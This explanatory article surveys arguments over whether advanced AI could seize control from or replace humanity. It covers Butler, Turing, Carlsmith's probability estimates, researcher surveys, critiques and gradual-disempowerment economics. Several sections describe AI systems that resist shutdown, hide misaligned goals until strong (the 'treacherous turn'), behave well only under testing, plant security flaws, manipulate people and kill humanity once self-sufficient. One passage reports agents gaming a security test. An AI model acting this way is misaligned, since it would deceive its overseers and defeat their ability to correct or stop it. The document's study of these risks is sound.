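# Could Advanced AI Control or Replace Humanity? Who Depends on Whom Between People and Machines

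## What control, replacement and dependence mean

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day take control of human affairs, and about whether machines that did so would still need people. They worry most about superintelligent systems, which nobody has built yet and which would do better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. A common reply to this worry is that AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so machines that got rid of people would soon stop running.

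That reply combines three claims: that machines cannot keep going without people, that being needed gives people power over the machines, and that people could still manage if they switched the machines off. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, so it helps to define the terms separately before taking a position.

### Control, and how people could lose it

Controlling a machine ordinarily means being able to correct, restrain or stop it. AI complicates this because people want systems that fill in whatever an instruction leaves out. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, borrow a scale of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, the system follows orders literally, which can do harm if an order is careless and is occasionally impossible (no system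 can carry out the order "disobey me"). Under implicit control, it interprets orders with common sense, and under intention-based control, it acts on a model of what the person wanted. Under delegated control, it no longer waits for orders and does whatever it predicts people would approve of. Each step guards better against careless orders but makes the system's behaviour harder to predict. Yampolskiy thinks full delegation would amount to losing control. Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

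Control also differs from alignment. An aligned system pursues the objectives its developers intend, and a misaligned one pursues goals that conflict with them. Uuk and colleagues note that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that people might also control a misaligned one with enough safeguards.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems that matter to their future. Official definitions differ mostly over how lasting that state has to be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so even a brief loss would count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which the systems operate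 outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) found no consensus among existing definitions that a policymaker could act on, and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and the paper's example is human extinction.

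*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for emergency response on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Suppose a country could still shut down its AI systems, but only by wrecking its own hospitals and power supply. No government would want to do it. The switch-off cost is the harm people would suffer by shutting down machines they have come to rely on. A high switch-off cost makes any later loss of control much harder to reverse, but it is not yet a loss of control, since the machines may be doing just what their owners want.

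### Takeover, gradual disempowerment and replacement

Following an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, where people hand over decisions until nobody can follow or check them. A takeover is an active loss in which AI systems seize power against people's will. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence as institutions come to rely on machines instead of people, without any seizure of power. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, the founding literature of AI safety mostly described it as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, while a rival view describes slow erosion through drift and dependency.

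Competition could cause people to lose control gradually, even if AI systems never try to take it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI systems have no reason to scheme for influence if people give it to them. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to deploy it widely and cut back on human checking, or lose to rivals that do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could leave people without control of their affairs, with nothing else in control either.

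Replacement means machines filling the roles people now fill. It comes in degrees, from one job up to a world without people, and it can happen without anyone losing control of a machine. For example, the owner of a container port might buy robot cranes and an AI dispatcher and let every docker go. The machines still stop whenever the owner tells them to, but they have replaced the dockers, who can no longer go on strike.

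If AI systems controlled a country's banks, telephone networks and weapons but had no robots able to repair a transformer, they would rule the country and still have to keep human repair crews alive and working. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* and studies whether AI could take over the world, wrote in early 2026 that such an arrangement is plausible. People can also lose control of software without being replaced by it. Computer worms, for example, have long spread and avoided detection, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

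### Butler and Turing

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published a letter in *The Press* of Christchurch titled "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". In a mock-solemn tone, it proposes that people are building their own successors and will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He compared this to people's dependence on animals: if every animal in Britain except people died and foreign trade stopped, a terrible number of people would die, and if humanity died out, machines would be as badly off or worse.

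Butler was just as sure that the machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world". In his picture, people are treated decently because the machines need them, much as sheep are given pasture, but people have no say in how things go. He also saw that this need might end, since it would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and people were already working towards that because it was profitable.

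The machine chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) attribute a longer version to an imaginary author, who fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine. In "The Machines—Continued", this author addresses the objection that a machine survives only as long as it serves people and must therefore remain their inferior. He answers that machines come to rule by serving ("they serve that they may rule"). His reasoning is economic. People who use the best machines thrive and those who neglect them fall behind, so everybody works at improving the machines, and no machine has to conquer anyone. To the objection that machines cannot breed, he replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it depends on bumblebees to reproduce, and that people play the same role for machines.

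Meanwhile, turning back becomes harder. The author reckons that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their tools, clothing and knowledge of mechanics. They therefore cannot destroy all machinery, but he urges them to destroy as much as they can spare, and quickly, because delay will only make the rebellion more painful. Butler also answers the complacent, arguing that most people will accept any arrangement that feeds and clothes them better and more cheaply, and that the change will be very gradual.

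Around 1951, the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* as if its machines might take control, though *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that they never do. He cited the book in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. Turing thought that if thinking machines were possible, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

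In another broadcast, on 15 May 1951, Turing conceded that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought the species would still feel humbled. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reproduces a modest claim from the same talk, that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine but will not replace a bulldozer or a steam-engine. Scholars still argue about how far Turing was joking. Either way, his prediction was about thought and did not involve the stokers and colliers who matter so much to Butler.

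### Who could manage without whom

Dependence is how much one party would lose if the other withdrew, given the substitutes it has. The sociologist Richard Emerson based a theory of power on it, and Butler's two thought experiments measure it, one for people's dependence on machines and the other for machines' dependence on people. A hospital with a generator loses little if the grid fails for an hour but a great deal if it fails for a month. The owner of a data centre can replace any one technician fairly soon but could not replace all technicians at once, so AI can depend heavily on people as a group and hardly at all on any particular person.

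Since dependence runs in both directions, there are four possible cases.

| | People can manage without the machines | People cannot manage without the machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines cannot persist without people** | Machines as dispensable tools: people could stop them and bear the cost | Mutual dependence: if either side withdraws, both suffer badly |
| **Machines can persist without people** | Mutual independence: either side could carry on alone | One-sided dependence: people need machines that do not need them |

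The lower row requires what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and multiply themselves if every human died. The table doesn't show who is in charge. Machines could give the orders under mutual dependence, as in the repair crew example, and people could in principle still give orders under one-sided dependence.

AI in late 2026 belongs in the top left. AI systems could not keep the power stations and chip factories they rely on running without people. People ran banks, hospitals and power grids without today's AI systems only a few years ago and could do so again, with some disruption. If "machines" includes pumps and ploughs, as it did for Butler, then people and machines depend on each other, as they did in his day.

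AI systems' abilities at computer work have changed quickly. In early 2026 Cotra wrote that AI agents already surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks but succeeded less often than people on long, open-ended projects, because they were worse at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Uuk and colleagues later graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties of AI systems, including strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate unaided, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 at the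 latest, a generation behind the newest. Skill at computer work also does not show that a machine can do physical work such as wiring a substation, and Cotra thought it clear that AI systems lacked the abilities they would need to survive without people.

### Four positions and five questions

Some researchers think misaligned machines could seize control and, once they had enough robots and industry of their own, do without people. Others expect no seizure but think machines could displace people gradually, through many separate decisions that each look sensible to whoever makes them. A third group thinks machines will keep needing people for physical work and unwritten know-how. Still others think people can stay in charge without being needed, so whether people are indispensable matters less than it seems.

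Five questions divide them:

- Would machines try to take control?
- How much human work do machines need today?
- Could machines take over that work, and when?
- Does being needed give people power?
- How far do people depend on machines, and could they still switch them off?

These questions matter more to some views than to others. If no machine would ever try to seize control, there is no reason to fear a seizure, but machines could still gradually displace people, because that doesn't require them to have ambitions. Anyone who relies on machines' need for people as a safeguard must show both that the need will last and that it gives people some power over the machines, and Butler rejected the second claim.

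## The view that machines could seize control and then do without people

Researchers who fear a takeover generally accept that AI needs human workers today. They expect a capable enough system to account for this and leave people alive until it has its own robots and industry.

Most versions of the argument build on *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

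### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that machines can become far more capable than people. Carlsmith notes that a human brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a computer can fill a warehouse. His argument requires only a system that outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that makes plans and understands what it could gain from power over people.

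Some people support this claim by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a cleverer species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also didn't steer human evolution, whereas people do shape the systems they build.

Such systems would then need goals that differ from the ones their makers intended. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The reward that developers use in training usually captures only part of what they want, and the training examples never cover every situation the system will meet later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. According to International Business Times'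 *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that engineers grow neural networks rather than designing them from a plan that anyone could inspect.

Bostrom adds that intelligence won't correct a bad goal, since a system could understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else. The premise is that such errors survive testing in a system good enough for a company to release. Carlsmith's argument requires only that alignment be much harder than building a misaligned system that looks attractive enough to deploy, and he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible.

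Some things, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, would help with almost any goal. They are called instrumental goals when a system seeks them for that reason. For example, a system whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible can't prove any after people switch it off, and it can prove more with more computers. It would have a reason to resist a shutdown and to take over data centres even if it had no hostility toward people. The argument is informal, though researchers have since tried to support it with theorems and experiments. It is strongest for open-ended goals pursued over a long time, because a system that only has to translate a letter would gain little from a second data centre.

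Carlsmith thinks this would make losing control of AI unlike other accidents. A power-seeking system would work against anyone who tried to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

While the system is weak, it does best to hide the conflict, because developers who noticed it would retrain or delete the system. It therefore cooperates until it is too strong for anyone to stop, and Bostrom calls the change in behaviour that follows the treacherous turn. To do this, the system has to know a good deal about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the preconditions that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave well only while they are being tested.

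The claim that a scheming AI would behave well to hide its plans makes the argument hard to check. If this is right, critics can't cite well-behaved chatbots as proof of safety. But good behaviour isn't evidence of scheming either, so people who fear a takeover need other evidence, such as catching a system in a deception.

Next, the system takes control, alone or with others. Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems that win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form alliances with people and other AI systems. Such systems could also plant security flaws in the software they write and later use them to control banks, supply chains and armies. This step assumes that people fail to stop them in time, even though early attempts may fail and serve as a warning. Nobody has worked this step out in much detail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that researchers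 had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and that loss of control need not end in catastrophe.

Even then, the system would still need human repair crews. It would therefore build robots, power plants and chip factories, or get people to build them. This would require machines that can do the physical work, and enough time without anyone destroying them.

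Once a system has seized control and no longer needs people, they still occupy land and consume energy that it could use for something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's observation that people consist of useful resources, such as "conveniently located atoms", and need many more to live, so the result could easily be that humanity quickly becomes extinct. Yudkowsky likewise argues that an AI system would not have to hate people to use their atoms for something else. Both assume that the system is indifferent to people. A system that cared about them even slightly might leave them a small share of what it controlled.

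Taking control and killing everyone therefore require different premises. Carlsmith's six premises end with the permanent disempowerment of humanity and include nothing about robots or power stations. An AI system that ruled the world and kept human repair crews at work could satisfy all of them. If machines still need people, that seriously weakens the claim that everyone dies, but it weakens Carlsmith's conclusion much less.

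### How likely Carlsmith thought it was

Carlsmith estimates the probability that all six premises will be true by 2070. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the six probabilities together.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
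| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

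The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure highly unstable. Raising only the two 40% judgements to 60%, for example, increases it to about 12%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's draft, thought that 5% was too low because it required 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which the commenter found hard to justify. The method may push the number down, because multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a small total even when each step is nearly certain. The estimate also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways, though Carlsmith would have added only a percentage point or two for them. Yudkowsky and Soares give no percentage, but their title implies a probability close to 100% once somebody builds superintelligence.

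None of these numbers come from observed frequencies. The table is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks alignment will be manageable disagrees with Carlsmith about the third row, and someone who expects governments to defeat an AI revolt disagrees with him about the fifth.

### Waiting until people are no longer needed

Those who fear a takeover answer the objection that AI would stop running without people by saying that the system would wait until it no longer needed them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, suggested in an interview at *MIT Technology Review*'s EmTech Digital conference in May 2023 that digital intelligence might keep people around for a while to keep the power stations running, but maybe not after that. He didn't explain how machines would stop needing people.

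*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how machines could seize control and then do without people. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI system becomes so useful to the American government that officials come to trust it. People set aside special economic zones where it can build robot factories, partly because they fear falling behind China. For a while the system works with people and makes many of them rich. In 2030, when the robot economy can run without people and they are in the way of its expansion, the system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

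In this story, people themselves make the machines independent, for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Ajeya Cotra likewise argues in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

The plan makes sense only if waiting improves the system's chances. Developers replace their models often, so a misaligned system that waited for years might be replaced before it could act, and its successor might have different goals. The system in *AI 2027* avoids this by designing its successor to serve the older system's goals. To do this, it has to solve the alignment problem that its developers failed to solve. A system that couldn't would have a reason to act early, while it still needed people, and would then be more likely to fail. The scenario also requires people to keep building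 robots regardless of the risk, which is easier to believe because robots would be profitable.

Cotra argues that if an AI system tried to take over soon, it would take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. Those steps might be hard to recognise. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which robots and AI systems do most of the work of keeping AI going, and nobody knows how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. Anyone who relied on machines' need for people to keep them safe might not notice when that need ended.

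### How many researchers share the fear

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers on the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The 2,778 participants, who had all recently published at one of six leading venues, were 15% of the people contacted. To test how much wording mattered, the survey team asked different participants slightly different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

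| What probability do you put on... | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing this outcome? | 5% (149 people) | 5% (1,321 people) |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing this outcome? | 10% (162 people) | 10% (661 people) |
| future AI advances causing this outcome within the next 100 years? | not asked | 5% (655 people) |

The answers are inconsistent. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the question about control should get the lower number, but in both years its number was twice as high. Perhaps people think a catastrophe is likelier when the question gives a cause. Grace and colleagues mention a far more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

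AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The organisers think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on.

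Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how the 2023 survey's questions framed extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to criticisms of the method and says misunderstandings make it seem less robust than it is. Low response rates are common in surveys of this size, but they make it unclear whether worried researchers were more likely to answer.

Even a perfect sample wouldn't reveal how many researchers expect a takeover, because the questions combine extinction with disempowerment. A respondent who fears that people will gradually hand over power could give the same answer as one who fears a revolt. The 2023 survey also asked which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not. The typical respondent therefore doesn't expect power-seeking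 systems by then, but could still see a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

Several insiders gave higher or more urgent estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

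The non-profit Palisade Research also published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. They know the technology well but are not a random sample of the people who build it.

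### El Louadi's critique

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis thinks that the whole argument lacks evidence. He argues that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both depend on the claims that an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence and that this superintelligence would be lethally misaligned. In an intelligence explosion, a machine improves itself, which makes it better at improving itself, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and El Louadi says that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion by November 2025.

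He argues that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles and that human researchers supplied every major advance in design. He also says that AI has improved smoothly, without sudden acceleration, as people applied more computing power to it. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

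These figures are weaker evidence than they look. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already near 90%, so the gains had to shrink however fast AI was improving. El Louadi calculated his graph of smooth progress from the growth in computing power and a formula that assumes a smooth relationship, rather than from measured results, so it couldn't have shown a sudden acceleration. His reference list also omits McKenzie et al. (2025), the review he quotes as calling the hypothesis irrelevant under current training methods.

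His main observation has held up better. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at improving itself further. The paper adds that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) also state that AI systems had not yet been able to improve themselves recursively. But 20 of the 25 leading researchers they interviewed in August and September 2025 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

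El Louadi's critique bears mostly on how quickly machines might become superintelligent. That matters a great deal for *AI 2027*, whose dates depend on AI systems speeding up AI research, but less for Carlsmith, who says he puts less weight than some others on self-improvement and very rapid progress. Years of steady, expensive work by human engineers could produce systems that satisfy his first premise. Slower progress would still help by giving people more time to notice and correct misaligned systems.

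El Louadi says less about misalignment. He claims, without citing a source, that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude every year. He also argues that AI systems' habit of flattering their users shows deference, the opposite of what proponents of the takeover argument predict. They could reply that developers wanted honest systems and got flattering ones, so flattery is an example of training going wrong.

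He also found no sign that AI systems act autonomously and strategically, a claim that has since become harder to defend. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. SMARTmania reports that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored and outwit it. Their behaviour was autonomous and harmful, but it isn't evidence that they were aiming for lasting control over people.

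El Louadi doesn't consider whether machines could run without people, so his critique doesn't affect the claim that a system could wait until it no longer needed them. He worries that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and from the few companies that control most of the computing power. Neither problem requires an intelligence explosion or a misaligned machine.

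## The view that people could be displaced gradually, without a seizure of power

People could lose control of their future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. If machines can fill these roles more cheaply, that need disappears, and institutions may gradually stop serving human interests without anyone planning it.

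According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions responsive to their needs in two ways. One is deliberate, through voting, strikes and boycotts. The other is unintended, because a government that let its workers starve would soon have no taxes and no army. The researchers think the second matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Tyrants have often treated people terribly, but their regimes still ran on human labour and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic needs.

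### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People therefore do most of the economy's work and decide most of what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which farmers, shippers and baristas provide because customers can pay for it. Most of those customers can pay because they have jobs.

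Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. An AI system might do both, so workers who lost their jobs to it might find no harder work to move to.

The competition that Bengio and colleagues warn of would push companies to adopt AI, because a company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computers it runs on and doesn't have to pay it a minimum wage. People might speed up this adoption themselves. A student who expects machines to take over translation has little reason to spend years learning it, and once few people train as translators, companies need the machines more.

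The result could be mild or harsh. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or government payments but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Entertainment could still be nearly free because machine thinking would be cheap, but food would be expensive because it requires farmland.

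### The state

Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need made states more responsive to them. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much less revenue when its citizens fell ill or left school early.

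Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the groups it recruits from risks a coup. Autonomous weapons would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance could let the police stop a protest before it starts. Rulers might also prefer AI officials because an AI that stayed under control wouldn't take bribes or build its own following.

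If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, the law might also become too complicated for anyone to understand without AI help.

### Culture

The paper treats culture as evolving. Beliefs, customs and stories compete, and the ones that people adopt and pass on survive. Some, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, help the people who use them, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now even the harmful ones needed living followers, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even consume most culture, a destructive ideology could keep spreading however badly its human followers fared.

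Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

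People would also have good reasons to let machines into their lives. AI companions can offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from their friends. Human culture could even flourish while losing influence. The paper compares this with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

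This part of the argument is the hardest to test. Economists can track labour's share of income, but there is no agreed measure of how well a culture serves people. Harmful ideas also spread widely long before AI.

### Why the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might fail to restrain companies, and voters might fail to restrain governments, because those with power in one sphere can use it to gain power in the others, whether or not people benefit. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could do the same with far more money.

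Attempts to help could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The paper proposes taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and statistics on AI's share of GDP. It predicts that limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. It also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

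Some people expect gradual displacement to end in extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity will gradually hand the Earth over to AI in a way that kills everyone. He thinks the most likely cause is the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. Ordinary businesses seeking profits would then have made AI self-sufficient. His estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

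### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes and profits, and they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. Countries whose governments rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, lack the first reason. Many of them have treated their citizens badly, which is part of what economists call the resource curse.

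Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office workers, then replace people further and further up the hierarchy. Governments would increasingly rely on taxes from AI companies and their customers. Some jobs might survive because people prefer a human, but that preference wouldn't always protect them. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government that doesn't need educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine mostly describe human owners and officials who stop needing everybody else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems themselves will end up with much of the power.

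The evidence from resource-rich states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

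Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine conclude that a democracy has a chance of escaping the intelligence curse and an autocracy probably doesn't, because surveillance and drones would remove the threat of revolt that helped the Omanis.

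Norway is only partly reassuring because oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, so the government still needs its taxpayers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Drago and Laine also cite, is a weak example for the other side. Its $24 trillion of minerals are still in the ground, and the World Bank attributes the country's poverty largely to conflict and bad government. Every oil state has also needed human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

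Oil states show that an industry's need for some workers doesn't protect everyone else. Equatorial Guinea's oil industry needs people to run the rigs, but most of the population is still poor. If AI still depended on a small number of chip engineers and electricians, those people might do well while the rest lost their influence.

### What could happen to wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to workers in such an economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, assumes that people learn how to automate every kind of valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

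He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science, must increase for the economy to keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and it might include the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

Because the number of people is roughly fixed, machines in the model eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. If only people could produce energy, for example, the shortage of energy would hold back the whole economy, so it would be worth using computing power to produce it. People might still be the only ones doing some supplementary work, because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

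Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power costs money and a worker saves some of it. But nobody can earn more than a machine would cost for the same work. Let *H* be the computing power it would take to replicate all human work and *Q* the computing power available. Labour's share of income is then at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

If *Q* equals *H*, workers can receive up to half of all income. If *Q* grows to 99 times *H*, they receive at most 1%, even if their wages haven't fallen. As *Q* keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in Restrepo's future economy hardly anyone would notice, which is what his title refers to.

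He also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI, because a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If their work were worth more there than in the AI economy, an efficient market would already have moved them there.

This argument requires human skill and computing power to be the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and its inhabitants would have to bid against AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to increase the supply of both. His conclusion is therefore close to Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome, in which people get richer but matter less. Whether the harsher outcome happens depends a lot on how scarce land and energy become. The researcher Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, is more pessimistic and guesses there is a one in three chance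 that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

Higher total wages wouldn't protect every worker. Someone whose skills are scarce because machines can't yet do one essential task could lose much of their pay as soon as machines can do it. Restrepo expects a smoother change if computing power is the main constraint, and sudden losses if progress depends on new algorithms.

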